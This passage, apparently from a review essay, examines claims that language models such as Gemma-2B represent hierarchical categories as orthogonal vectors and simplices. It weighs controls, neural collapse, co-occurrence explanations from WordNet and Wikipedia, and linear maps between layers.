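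Real vectors would not give exactly zero in this test, even if the structure were sound, because noise makes an average over a limited number of words too long. For example, if a parent has 200 tokens and every pair has a cosine of 0.1, no child differs from any other, yet fitting the parent on 100 tokens and a child on 25 others gives a cosine of −0.13. A cleaner comparison would not depend on the parent's length. It would fit the animal vector on half of the animals and check whether the mammals and the reptiles in the other half have the same average projection on it, as Theorem 4 requires. The steering test in the 2025 paper is close to this comparison, but it uses the same words for fitting and testing.

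A different control would keep similar words together and make only the hierarchy meaningless. For example, the parent could be animal and the child could be the animals whose names begin with a letter from A to F, which is not a meaningful kind of animal. With plain averages over all the words and the same pairwise cosine of 0.1, the child–parent difference is exactly perpendicular to the animal vector. With separate 70% samples and a child of 50 tokens, the cosine between the difference and the animal vector is −0.04. This child passes the published test more easily than the invented mammals did, because an arbitrary subset of animals is a representative sample of animals, whereas mammals resemble one another and may pull the animal vector towards themselves.

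Neither the critics nor Park and colleagues ran either control. The critics' nonsense lists contain unrelated objects rather than similar words in a false hierarchy. In the 70% test, some of the child's words are still in the parent's sample, and Nava and Wyart's version has the same overlap.

### How much of each claim survives

The critics were right about the evidence available when they wrote. A right angle between a parent's vector and the child–parent difference carries almost no information when both come from complete, nested word sets, as in the scatter plots and heatmaps of June 2024. The broader claim that the results are trivial in high dimensions is weaker. It gives the wrong prediction for random parents, and it doesn't explain why, with separate samples, the cosine stays near zero for trained vectors but not for shuffled ones. Word forms may explain part of that gap, but they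 are unlikely to explain all of it because sibling concepts have such similar vectors in the real model.

Park and colleagues' evidence supports a narrower claim than hierarchical orthogonality suggests. Their controls support the idea that an animal vector in Gemma-2B carries over to animals outside its sample and gives the different kinds of animal roughly equal weight. These results concern the parent concept, animal. They don't establish that the model represents mammals as a distinct category, since a group of animals picked by first letter should produce the same orthogonality. The better evidence for a distinct mammal category is the similarity between siblings such as mammal and bird, which disappears after shuffling.

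## Categories as simplices and polytopes

Definition 7 of Park and colleagues uses a polytope to describe the shape of a whole category, while similarity compares only two concepts at a time, such as mammal and bird. For {mammal, bird, fish, reptile}, the polytope is a tetrahedron unless the four concept vectors lie in one plane. The definition also applies to sets whose members have nothing in common.

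Under the definition and hierarchical orthogonality, {animal, plant} is a segment, {mammal, bird, fish, reptile} is a tetrahedron perpendicular to that segment, and {dog, tiger, elephant} is a triangle perpendicular to both. The three shapes span 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 dimensions. Park and colleagues call this arrangement of the hierarchy a direct sum of polytopes.

### Why the polytope should be a simplex

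Proposition 9 states that the concept vectors of k mutually exclusive attributes form a simplex with k − 1 dimensions if the model can set the attributes' probabilities freely. Setting them freely means that for every way of dividing the probability among the attributes, some hidden state produces that division.

The proof for three values is by contradiction, so it begins with vectors that lie on a line. For example, mammal could be at (−1, 0), bird at (1, 0) and fish at (3, 0), with each word at its category's point. Adding (1, 0) to the hidden state makes fish more likely, but it also raises the scores of bird words by 2 relative to mammal words, which multiplies the odds between them by 7.4. Park and colleagues consider only directions along the line, but the same problem arises in other directions, because a component perpendicular to the line changes all three scores by the same amount.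 The model therefore can't make fish more likely without also shifting the odds between mammals and birds, which contradicts the assumption that it can.

If we move fish to (0, 2), the three vectors form a triangle. The direction (0, 1) points towards the fish corner and is perpendicular to the side between mammal and bird. Adding it raises the scores of fish words by 2 and leaves those of the other two categories unchanged. For more than three values, Park and colleagues extend the argument by induction. Each corner needs a direction that points towards it and is perpendicular to the face formed by the others.

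The assumption could fail for ordered categories. Suppose a model places "cold", "warm" and "hot" at −1, 0 and 1 on a line. The score of "warm" is then always the average of the other two, so whenever "cold" and "hot" are equally likely, "warm" is as likely as each of them. Such a model could never predict that something is either hot or cold but not warm.

If the concept vectors are exact, a shorter proof works without the assumption about probabilities. If mammal, bird and fish lay on a line, the fish vector would be a weighted sum of the mammal and bird vectors. By Theorem 4, "trout" has a dot product of zero with both of those, so its dot product with the fish vector would be zero too. But Theorem 4 also implies that this dot product is positive. Exact vectors for non-overlapping categories therefore always form a simplex. A real model's vectors are only approximate, so experiments are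 needed to measure how closely its categories follow this pattern.

### Words at the corners in Gemma-2B

Corollary 10 concerns the projection of every word vector onto the subspace spanned by the differences between the corners, which has three dimensions for four categories. If the concept vectors are exact, all the words in one category project to a single point, and all words outside the four categories project to the origin. Adding a vector from this subspace to the hidden state therefore changes the odds between categories but not the odds between words within a category.

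Park and colleagues plotted two such projections for Gemma-2B, using their lists of animal words. The first shows the space spanned by the mammal, bird and fish vectors. The words gather near the corners of a triangle, and the projected animal vector is perpendicular to that triangle. The second uses the differences between the mammal, bird, fish and reptile vectors, and the words gather near the corners of a tetrahedron.

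A category's words do not always land on its corner. In the earlier three-dimensional example, mammal was at (2, 2, 0), bird at (2, 0, 2) and "dog" at (2, 2, −2). Along the direction from mammal to bird, the mammal corner lies 1.41 from the origin and "dog" lies 2.83 from it on the same side. Under the exact theory, words land on the corners only if siblings are orthogonal. In Gemma-2B, words gather at the corners of categories with similar vectors, which fits the approximate version better.

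### Random categories have corners too

Golechha and colleagues objected in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the polytope results are as trivial as the orthogonality results, because nonsense categories and an untrained matrix also gave simplices.

A set of k random vectors in a space with at least k dimensions almost never fits into fewer than k − 1 dimensions, so three estimated concept vectors will almost always form a triangle. Even if a model's true vectors for "cold", "warm" and "hot" lay on a line, estimation error would move them off it.

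Golechha and colleagues also argue that a random vector is very unlikely to lie inside the convex hull of the others. With fewer points than dimensions, the hull has no volume, like a flat triangle in a room. For larger numbers of points, they cite a theorem by Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi about points drawn uniformly from a ball. When the dimension $d$ is high, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull of the earlier ones only once there are more than about $2^{d/2}/d$ of them. For Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, that is about $10^{305}$ points, far more than there are tokens. It is therefore unsurprising that the vectors of other concepts lie outside a triangle of animal categories.

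Park replied that the paper's contribution was to give concept vectors a length, which makes polytopes possible. He added that the theory predicts not only a simplex but also that the words should concentrate at its corners, though he acknowledged that in practice they are slightly dispersed.

Corollary 10 does make this stronger prediction, but the Gemma-2B plots don't test it, because Park and colleagues estimated the corners from the same words they plotted. If concept vectors are plain averages, each category's words are centred exactly on its corner, whatever the words mean. Suppose we shuffle the whitened vectors and make three categories of 100 tokens each. Each corner is then about √(2048/100) ≈ 4.5 from the origin, and the corners are about 6.4 apart. The words scatter around their corner with a standard deviation of about 1 in each direction, so a plot would show three well-separated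 clusters at the corners of a triangle. Three random samples of tokens from a single category would give a similar picture.

### Testing a simplex

Held-out words, which are left out of the estimate, distinguish a real category from a random one. In the shuffled example, they have no tendency towards any corner, so they would cluster in the middle of the triangle, about 3.7 from each corner. In a model that separates mammals from birds and fish, the held-out mammals should land near the mammal corner.

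Researchers sometimes also look for equal angles, the mark of a regular simplex. To find the angle, subtract the average of the corners, so that the k resulting vectors add up to zero. If they all have length one and every pair has the same cosine c, the squared length of their sum is

$$0 = k + k(k-1)\,c \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = -\frac{1}{k-1}$$

This is −0.5 for three categories, −0.33 for four and −0.2 for six. Equal angles are weak evidence that the geometry reflects meaning, because random vectors of equal length are nearly orthogonal and so also form a nearly regular simplex. Proposition 9 doesn't require equal angles either. If reptiles resemble birds more than they resemble mammals, we would expect the reptile corner to be closer to the bird corner than to the mammal corner.

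| Measurement | Shuffled words, categories of equal size | Trained model with distinct categories |
|---|---|---|
| Corners span k − 1 dimensions | Yes | Yes |
| Words used in the estimate gather at the corners | Yes | Yes |
| Centred corners have cosines near −1/(k − 1) | Yes | Only if all pairs are equally similar |
| Held-out words gather at the corners | No, they gather in the middle | Yes |

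Park and colleagues ran a test that comes close to the last row. They checked whether held-out WordNet words project to 1 on their own category's vector, but they didn't compare a word's position with the corners of sibling categories. In the three-dimensional example, a word at (2, 0, 0) is an animal but neither a mammal nor a bird, and it lies exactly halfway between the mammal and bird corners. Its projection on the mammal vector would still be 0.5 in the units of that test. Projecting onto the differences between siblings is a stricter test because it removes the shared animal component.

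### Neural collapse

Other reasons to expect simplices don't depend on Park and colleagues' definitions. The best known comes from image classifiers. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020), Papyan and colleagues tracked the final-layer vectors of classifiers late in training. The vectors for images of the same class converged towards their average. Measured from their common centre, the class averages became equally long, and the cosine between any two approached −1/(C − 1) for C classes, the widest separation possible for C vectors at equal angles to one another. The vector that the classifier used to score each class became proportional to that class's centred average.

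Neural collapse is a result about specific labels, and it doesn't allow for a hierarchy above them. A fully collapsed classifier places images of cars as far from images of trucks as from images of dogs. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) discusses neural collapse and hierarchical orthogonality as related findings, but they have different implications for sibling concepts. Park and colleagues expect mammal and bird to be more similar than mammal and furniture, whereas complete collapse would make the two pairs equally dissimilar.

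Language models also differ from image classifiers because the same text can have several continuations. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues therefore treat training as classification with several correct labels in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024). In their mathematical model, each context can have any vector, and there are at least as many dimensions as words in the vocabulary. They make a table with a row for each word and a column for each context, mark with a one or a zero whether the word ever follows the context, and subtract each column's average. They find that after long training, the angles between word vectors roughly approach the angles between the table's rows. They prove this for symmetric cases and found a close match in small transformers, one of which had a vocabulary of 104 words and 128-dimensional vectors.

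A small invented example shows how categories could become corners. Suppose "An animal with fur is a" precedes only "dog" and "cat", "An animal with feathers is a" precedes only "robin" and "owl", and "An animal with gills is a" precedes only "trout" and "shark". Each column of the table contains two ones and four zeros, so its average is 1/3. The rows are then:

| Words | Fur | Feathers | Gills |
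|---|---|---|---|
| dog, cat | 2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| robin, owl | −1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| trout, shark | −1/3 | −1/3 | 2/3 |

Words in the same category have the same row, and the cosine between rows of different categories is −0.5, so the six words form an equilateral triangle with two words at each corner. If each context instead allowed only one word, and each word had one context, the six words would be at the six corners of a regular simplex, as in neural collapse, and their positions would no longer show the categories. The simplex of categories therefore depends on contexts that accept any member of a category.

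Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, applied this approach to nested categories, using sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". The largest component of the table separated animals from plants, and the second separated mammals from other animals. A two-layer transformer distinguished animals from plants by the twentieth pass through the data and learned finer distinctions, such as living in water, between the fortieth and two-hundredth passes. The researchers also grouped words in GPT-2 by the signs of their leading components and found many recognisable categories, but they didn't measure whether these groups formed simplices. GPT-2 also has far more words than dimensions, so the theory doesn't strictly apply.

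Most long contexts also occur only once in the training data, so each has a single correct next word. Under the theory of neural collapse, this should eventually erase the categories. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) studied the process with artificial languages. In the simplest, each input has one of two colours and one of four shapes, and the label is the combination, such as red circle. Early in training, inputs that shared a colour or a shape had similar vectors, even though the training objective treated all labels as unrelated. After thousands of passes through the data, the models moved towards the equal-angled simplex, in which a red circle is as far from a red square as from a blue star. Larger models showed both stages more strongly.

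These experiments suggest that semantic categories form at an earlier stage of training than a perfectly regular simplex of labels. Large language models mostly see each text once, so they may never reach the later stage, though Zhao and colleagues leave this question open. Zhao and colleagues measured context vectors, whereas Park and colleagues measured unembedding vectors. Even so, the similarity between siblings in Gemma-2B is what one would expect of a model that has not fully collapsed.

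In 2022, Elhage and colleagues also found polytopes in a toy model of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Park and colleagues suggest that their theory partly explains those shapes. It can't explain all of them, because the toy model's features also formed pentagons. A pentagon has five corners in two dimensions, so it isn't a simplex, and Proposition 9 rules it out for five categories whose probabilities the model can set freely. The toy model's shapes more likely come from a shortage of dimensions, which pushes features apart to reduce interference.

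### Languages of one family

Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, looked for simplices among four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance languages (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese) in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. They took word translations from a bilingual dictionary and Google Translate, kept the single-token ones, and whitened the unembedding vectors. In all three models, each family's languages formed a simplex-like shape. The four Germanic languages formed a tetrahedron roughly perpendicular to the vector for Germanic as a whole, and more closely related languages were closer together.

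Any four vectors would form a tetrahedron, so that shape is weak evidence. The right angle is also weak evidence, because each language's word set is nested in the family's. Marinov and colleagues included controls for the directions between languages, but not for the simplices. They compared the differences between translated words with differences between random words, and they left each word pair out of the average they tested it against. Most of the 28 language pairs passed, with weaker results for close relatives such as Dutch and Swedish. A shuffled version of the simplex plots, with held-out words, would show whether each language's words gather at its corner.

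Marinov and colleagues' measurements of the angles between language pairs are more informative. If the eight languages formed a regular simplex, the direction from English to French would be perpendicular to the direction from German to Spanish, because the two pairs have no language in common. Random vectors would give the same result. But if the model also represents language families, the two directions should point partly the same way, because both go from a Germanic language to a Romance one. Marinov and colleagues found that most pairs without a common language were nearly orthogonal, and that the exceptions followed known relationships between languages. They base their conclusions on these exceptions because whitening in many dimensions can produce near-orthogonality by itself.

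Spelling could explain part of the overlap. "Hand" is a word in English, Dutch and Swedish, but the model has only one unembedding vector for the token, and this shared vector pulls the three corners together. Shared words also violate Proposition 9's requirement that the languages be mutually exclusive. Marinov and colleagues note that shared vocabulary and spelling habits, such as the capitalization of German nouns, affect the geometry. They tested only Indo-European languages in the Latin alphabet, where such overlaps are common. Repeating the measurement without the shared words would show how much of the family structure remains.

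## The statistical view: the geometry follows from which words occur together

The functional view doesn't explain why training would produce vectors that steer cleanly. In May 2026 Nava and Wyart tried to derive the geometry from text. They argue that words close together in WordNet tend to occur near each other in text, and that this is enough to give word vectors most of the structure Park and colleagues found. Unlike the functional view, their theory also predicts that broad distinctions, such as animal against plant, account for more of the variation among word vectors than fine ones, such as bird against fish.

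### Counting which words occur together

Nava and Wyart took English Wikipedia as of November 2023, kept only the nouns listed in WordNet, and counted pairs of words up to 16 positions apart, giving nearby pairs more weight. Let $P_{ij}$ be the share of all counted pairs that consist of words i and j, and $P_i$ the overall share of word i. If words fell at random, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_iP_j$. Their statistic compares the two:

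$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

It is 0 for a pair that co-occurs as often as expected by chance, and it lies between −2 and 2. Near 0 it approximately equals the logarithm of $P_{ij}/P_iP_j$, a standard measure of word association.

The central assumption is that $M_{ij}$ depends on average only on the number of steps between the two words in WordNet, and falls as that number grows. Nava and Wyart sampled 5,000 pairs at each distance from zero to six steps and fitted the curve $f(d) = 1.967\,e^{-1.235d}$. For a tree in which organism branches into animal and plant, animal into bird and fish, and plant into flower and tree, the curve gives:

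| Steps | Example | f(d) | Co-occurrence relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | bird, bird | 1.967 | 120 times |
| 1 | bird, animal | 0.572 | 1.80 times |
| 2 | bird, fish | 0.166 | 1.18 times |
| 3 | bird, plant | 0.048 | 1.05 times |
| 4 | bird, flower | 0.014 | 1.01 times |

Co-occurrence fell with distance even among pairs whose nearest shared ancestors lie at the same depth, so distance is not just a proxy for how specific that ancestor is. The assumption is about averages, and the error bars on the curve are standard errors, which show how precisely 5,000 pairs estimate the average. Individual pairs may vary widely around it. For example, "dog" and "leash" are far apart in WordNet but surely co-occur a lot.

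To get from counts to vectors, Nava and Wyart use a result about word2vec, a 2013 method that learns a vector for each word from the words around it. To a good approximation, its training finds vectors whose dot products reproduce M. One can therefore skip the training and compute the vectors from the matrix, which is what Nava and Wyart did, keeping 2,048 dimensions to match Gemma-2B. (The Wikipedia matrix has some negative eigenvalues, which no set of dot products can have. They dropped these and found that the rest still decayed with distance.)

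### Patterns on a tree of seven words

For the seven organism words, M is a seven-by-seven table whose entries come from the curve. Multiplying a list of seven numbers, one per word, by the table replaces each number with a weighted sum of all seven, with the heaviest weights on the nearest words. An eigenvector is a list that the table simply multiplies by a single factor, called its eigenvalue. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate of the word vectors, and its eigenvalue determines how widely the words spread along that coordinate.

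One pattern gives "bird" 1, "fish" −1 and every other word 0. After multiplication by the matrix, the number for "bird" is f(0) − f(2) = 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80, and the number for "fish" is −1.80. Every other word is as far from "bird" as from "fish" ("animal" is one step from each), so its two contributions cancel and its number stays 0. The pattern is therefore an eigenvector, because the matrix just multiplies it by 1.80.

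The animal–plant split involves more words. Give "animal" 1, "bird" and "fish" 0.867 each, the three plant words the corresponding negative numbers, and "organism" 0. The new number for "animal" is

$$1.967 + 2(0.867)(0.572) - 0.166 - 2(0.867)(0.048) = 2.71$$

and the numbers for "bird" and "fish" grow by the same factor. "Bird" and "fish" add nearly 1 to the number for "animal", while the three plant words subtract only 0.25, because they are further away. The broad split is larger because more words support it.

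The same calculation gives all seven eigenvalues:

| Eigenvalue | Pattern |
|---|---|
| 3.47 | All seven words positive |
| 2.71 | Animal, bird and fish against plant, flower and tree |
| 1.80 | Bird against fish |
| 1.80 | Flower against tree |
| 1.73 | Organism against the four words at the bottom |
| 1.20 | Animal, flower and tree against plant, bird and fish |
| 1.06 | Top and bottom levels against the middle one |

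Theorem 1 in the paper generalises this to any full binary tree. If M depends only on distance, its eigenvectors can be chosen so that each is one of two kinds. The first kind gives the same number to all words at the same depth, like the patterns at 3.47, 1.73 and 1.06. The second kind has opposite values on the two halves of the tree below a single word and is zero elsewhere. The proof uses the cancellation we saw with "bird" and "fish". Swapping the two halves changes no distances, so multiplying a pattern of the second kind by M keeps it opposite on the two halves and zero elsewhere.

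By Theorem 2, if f is positive and decreasing, the largest eigenvalue belongs to a depth pattern in which every word is positive, and the leading split of a taller subtree is at least as large as that of a shorter one. The table that governs splits in a short subtree is a corner of the table for a taller one, and adding rows and columns to a symmetric table can't lower its largest eigenvalue. In the example, the corner is the single number 1.80, and the larger table, with rows (1.80, 0.74) and (0.74, 2.11), has a largest eigenvalue of 2.71.

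The theorems don't determine where the remaining depth patterns fall. In this tree, one of them, at 1.73, is so close to the bird–fish split that a little noise would mix the two, but the animal–plant split is well separated from its neighbours. The results also extend to trees with more than two branches per word, as long as all words at the same depth have the same number of branches. WordNet is far less regular, so the theorems are an idealisation for most of it.

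### Broad distinctions first in learning

The idea that hierarchical data has its strongest patterns at the top is older than language models of this kind. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied a network that learns the properties of things, for example that a canary can fly. The network has two layers of weights and no nonlinear step, which makes its learning exactly solvable. They decomposed the correlations between items and properties into patterns, each with a singular value s that measures its strength, and showed that a network starting from small weights of size ε learns a pattern in a time of about

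$$t \approx \frac{\tau}{s}\,\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon}$$

where τ depends on the learning rate. Doubling s roughly halves the time. When the data come from a branching tree, broader distinctions have larger singular values, so the network separates animals from plants first, then birds from fish. In between it makes a characteristic mistake: its belief that a salmon can fly rises while it knows only that a salmon is an animal, then falls once it tells fish from birds.

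This order depends on the network as well as the data, because a network with a single layer of weights learns all the patterns at about the same time. The theory describes when a network learns a distinction, while Nava and Wyart's describes how much space the distinction takes up in the trained vectors. Both depend on the same kind of spectrum, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis saw the same order in their two-layer transformer. Nava and Wyart also explain how the spectrum arises from ordinary text, which has no explicit list of each thing's properties.

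### Tests on trees of fifteen words

For a quantitative test, Nava and Wyart sampled full binary trees of depth 3 from WordNet, each with one root word and eight words at the bottom. They used only words that are single tokens in Gemma and have one clear sense, which left 11,735 words and 21 possible roots. They drew up to 5,000 trees per root. For each tree, they compared the eigenvectors predicted by the fitted curve with those of the matrix of actual dot products, both for the word2vec-style vectors and for Gemma-2B's whitened unembedding vectors.

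Comparing eigenvectors one by one wouldn't work. The bird–fish and flower–tree splits have the same eigenvalue, so any mixture of the two is an equally valid eigenvector. Nava and Wyart instead compared the spaces spanned by the top k eigenvectors:

$$g(k) = \frac{1}{k}\,\lVert U_k^\top V_k\rVert_F^2$$

The columns of $U_k$ are the measured eigenvectors and those of $V_k$ are the predicted ones. The formula adds up the squared cosines between every measured and every predicted eigenvector and divides by k. The result is 1 if the two sets span the same space and about k/15 if the measured space is random (0.27 for k = 4). Subtracting k/15 and summing over all k gives one score per tree, with a maximum of 7.

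The study used two shuffled controls. One reassigned vectors to words across the whole vocabulary, and the other only swapped the positions of the fifteen vectors within each tree. The second is stricter, since fifteen words about living things may resemble each other in ways unrelated to their positions in the tree. On average, both word2vec and Gemma matched the predictions better than either control. The result also held with a different decay curve. When the trees were cut to seven words, which allowed 144 roots, most of the trees scored above the stricter control.

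The test is more informative than a cosine near zero because it predicts how fifteen vectors are arranged. But the 5,000 trees share one root and reuse many of the same words, so they provide far fewer than 5,000 independent tests. The prediction for Gemma also depends only on distances in the tree, so any set of vectors whose similarity falls with WordNet distance should score well, whatever the cause. Gemma's score therefore confirms more precisely what the heatmaps of Park and colleagues had suggested. It is consistent with co-occurrence as the cause but does not establish it. Pairs of words whose similarity does not match their WordNet distance would better separate the explanations. If co-occurrence shapes Gemma's vectors, "dog" and "leash" should be more similar than their distance in WordNet implies.

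### Deleting the co-occurrences

The most direct causal evidence that word co-occurrence shapes the geometry comes from the months of the year. Nava and Wyart also co-wrote an earlier paper with a similar theory, *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026). How often two months occur together depends mainly on the interval between them. The paper proves that this symmetry puts the months on a circle, and that the slowest variation over the year has the largest eigenvalues, much as the broadest split does in a tree. It lists hierarchical geometry as still unexplained.

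They then deleted every co-occurrence of two months from a matrix of 25,000 words. The 1,000-dimensional vectors computed from this matrix still placed the months on a circle in the right order. The missing information can be recovered from the rest of the vocabulary, since "ski" appears near "December" more often than near "August". Adding a handful of strongly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover the order, while adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

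If hierarchies work the same way, shared neighbours such as "zoo" would be enough to give the vectors for "bird" and "fish" a common animal component, even if neither word appeared near "animal". That would make the statistical account more robust than the seven-word example suggests, because an unusual count for one pair of words would matter little. It would also mean that the direct counts Nava and Wyart fitted are only part of the cause. The deletion experiment is easy to repeat with a taxonomy, but even a positive result would apply only to word vectors computed from counts. Showing the same effect in Gemma would require training a language model on altered text.

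### Right angles as a by-product

Nava and Wyart also built vectors for WordNet words from the fitted curve alone, without using a language model, and ran Park and colleagues' estimator on them with separate 70% samples for each concept. The cosines between parent vectors and child–parent differences still clustered near zero, as in Gemma, while random parents gave cosines well away from zero. Shuffling the vectors, a control reported in an appendix, also moved the cosines away from zero.

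The seven-word tree shows where the right angle comes from and why it is inexact. Suppose the animal vector is the plain average of the vectors for "animal", "bird" and "fish", and the bird vector is just the vector for "bird". The dot product of the animal vector with itself is 0.947, and with the bird vector it is 0.902. Because these are nearly equal, the animal vector is nearly orthogonal to bird − animal. The cosine between them is −0.044, an angle of about 92.5 degrees. The calculation contains no noise, so noise does not cause the deviation from 90 degrees.

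The word "animal" causes the deviation. It is one step from both "bird" and "fish", which are two steps from each other, so it is closer to the average than they are. Without "animal" in the word set, the cosine is exactly zero for any curve f, even one that increases with distance, because "bird" and "fish" are mirror images. The near-zero cosine therefore comes from the symmetry between siblings and is weak evidence that co-occurrence decays with distance. The order of the eigenvectors is a better test of that assumption.

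The same vectors also steer fairly well. Adding the animal vector to a hidden state would raise the scores of the seven words by these amounts:

| Word | Rise in score |
|---|---|
| animal | 1.04 |
| bird, fish | 0.90 |
| organism | 0.30 |
| plant | 0.09 |
| flower, tree | 0.03 |

Exact concept vectors would give one value for the first three words and another for the rest. Here the odds between "bird" and "fish" don't change, and the odds of "animal" against "bird" rise by about 14%. Vectors built from a decay curve and a tree therefore come close to Park and colleagues' clean steering.

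This weakens the functional view as an explanation, since the geometry doesn't require a mechanism devoted to hierarchy. It also counts against the claim that the geometry is only an artifact, because the agreement with the predicted eigenvectors disappears when the vectors are shuffled, and high dimension doesn't explain why animal and plant separate before bird and fish.

The vectors built from the curve, however, reproduced the pattern of the cosines with more scatter than Gemma's own vectors did, even though the theory has no noise and a real model does. The estimator or the small number of words per concept may explain this, but Gemma may also have learned something about categories that pairwise counts leave out.

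Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, studied 44 language and vision models. At every layer, they found a cosine near zero between a parent concept's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors. Some of the vision models learned from images alone, so word co-occurrence can't explain their result. A broader statistical account could, since robins look more like owls than like trout. But Shang and colleagues represented each concept by a plain average, which easily produces right angles when the parent's average includes the child's examples.

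### Arising from statistics and being used

Nava and Wyart conclude that this organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". Their evidence supports a weaker claim, that the organisation can arise without any pressure towards clean steering. It doesn't show whether the model uses the organisation once it exists.

In the last layer, the geometry almost inevitably affects the model's predictions, because any hidden state with the component that animal words share makes all of them more likely. The statistical and functional explanations are compatible. A text about a zoo makes many animal words likely without indicating which one comes next, and a shared animal component is an efficient way to predict that. Training builds the component because it improves predictions on such text.

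The two views explain departures from a right angle differently. Park and colleagues attribute them to imperfect training. Under the statistical view, some have a definite cause and sign, such as the extra pull of the animal vector on the word "animal". One could look for this effect in Gemma by comparing a category's name with its other members.

For earlier layers, showing that a model uses the geometry requires separate evidence. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of arithmetic in language models, counts a shape as used only if there is evidence that changing it changes the output. Karkada and colleagues derive geometry from statistics and accept that models use some of it, such as circles in calendar arithmetic.

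Corpus statistics also can't account for structure that exists only in a prompt. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) described a binary tree over meaningless tokens to several models, which couldn't have learned its relations from training text, and measured the hidden states just before the answer. In Gemma-31B and Qwen-27B, distances between the tokens' representations followed differences in depth, with rank correlations of about 0.9 for trees of depth 2 and 0.73 and 0.63 for depth 4. Co-occurrence within the prompt wasn't the main cause either, since listing siblings far apart removed some of the closeness between them but left the correlation with depth unchanged.

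The shape differs from the one Nava and Wyart describe. Tokens at the same depth grouped together and parents were furthest from their children, whereas in the corpus-based tree "bird" is nearest to "animal". For sequences such as a scrambled week, David and Fomin also replaced one item's internal activation with another's, and the model gave the answer for the second item, which shows that it uses the imposed structure. They did not do this for trees.

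## Hierarchy in the intermediate layers

David and Fomin measured hidden states, but most of the evidence on hierarchical orthogonality comes from the unembedding vectors, which are the same for every text and exist only for single tokens. In the intermediate layers, a word's vector depends on the words before it, and a name of several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth", also has a hidden state. Categories may not be arranged at the same right angles in these layers, because later layers can transform the hidden states nonlinearly.

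### Whitening without a vocabulary

Whitening is also harder to justify in earlier layers. Park and colleagues' estimate relies on a fixed vocabulary, but an intermediate layer has no fixed list of vectors, because every text produces new ones. Whitening them requires choosing a set of texts. That choice affects the angles, just as removing "reine" from the four-word vocabulary did, and two sets of texts may differ by far more than one word.

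Researchers have handled the geometry of the intermediate layers in different ways. Hu, Niu and Varma, in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, compared only the similarities between hidden states, without using the geometry that the softmax provides. Shang and colleagues whitened each model's hidden states using the covariance of their own inputs. A third group used the ordinary dot product.

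### A linear map from child to parent

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues built five hierarchies for *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, covering locations, research topics, persons, organisations and organisms. The location hierarchy uses "part of" instead of "is a", so Cairo is part of Egypt, Egypt is part of Northern Africa, and Northern Africa is part of Africa. They studied Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B, and kept only the entities that each model could assign to the right parent in a multiple-choice question, so the results concern relations the model could already identify. For Llama 3.1 8B, this left 25,037 of 27,971 locations but only 1,959 of 4,464 research topics.

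Their method, linear hierarchical encoding, approximates the model's computation between two layers with a separate linear map for each domain and each step of the hierarchy, such as from countries to regions. In Llama 3.1 8B, they took the child's hidden state s from layer 12 and the parent's hidden state o from layer 21, averaged over the parent's tokens. The map is

$$o \approx W s + b$$

where W is the average matrix of derivatives over eight examples. It describes how a small change in the child's state changes the parent's. They then ran the map backwards, using only its strongest directions (160 in this model), to get a vector in the child's layer:

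$$v = W^{\dagger}(o-b)$$

They averaged these vectors over the examples with the same parent and scaled the result to length one. This gives, for example, a direction for "part of Japan".

Sakata and colleagues used these directions in two tests. To measure accuracy, they took the dot product of a child's hidden state with every parent's direction and checked whether the right parent had the highest value. To measure intervention success, they replaced one parent's direction with another's. For example, in "Paris is part of", they subtracted the direction for France from the hidden state of "Paris" and added the one for Germany. The intervention succeeded if "Germany" became more likely than "France".

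The researchers split each hierarchy into training and test branches just below the root. For locations, they trained the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa, so none of the test cities or countries appeared in the training examples. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. One baseline used the average hidden state of a parent's children. The other was a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier, which had an advantage because its training data included part of the test set.

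| Domain | Accuracy: map | Average | Classifier | Intervention success: map | Average | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Persons | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Organisations | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

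These scores average over levels of very different difficulty. The organisms have 6 groups at the top level and 48 at the next, so a random guess would be right 17% of the time at the top level and 2% at the next.

The method correctly placed "dolphin" among the cetaceans but put it under fish at the next level up. It also put Leping, a Chinese city, in both India and Eastern Asia. The answers can contradict each other because a separate map produces each one. On the functional view, the cetacean vector contains the mammal vector, so a hidden state that points towards cetaceans should also point towards mammals. A few errors don't refute this view, but the method doesn't test it either.

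Another reason the method can't test hierarchical orthogonality is that it scales every direction to length one, so it can't check whether the child's vector contains the parent's exactly once. The directions also describe different things at different levels. The direction for Japan describes cities in Japan, while the direction for Eastern Asia describes countries in Eastern Asia, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give what Japan adds to Eastern Asia.

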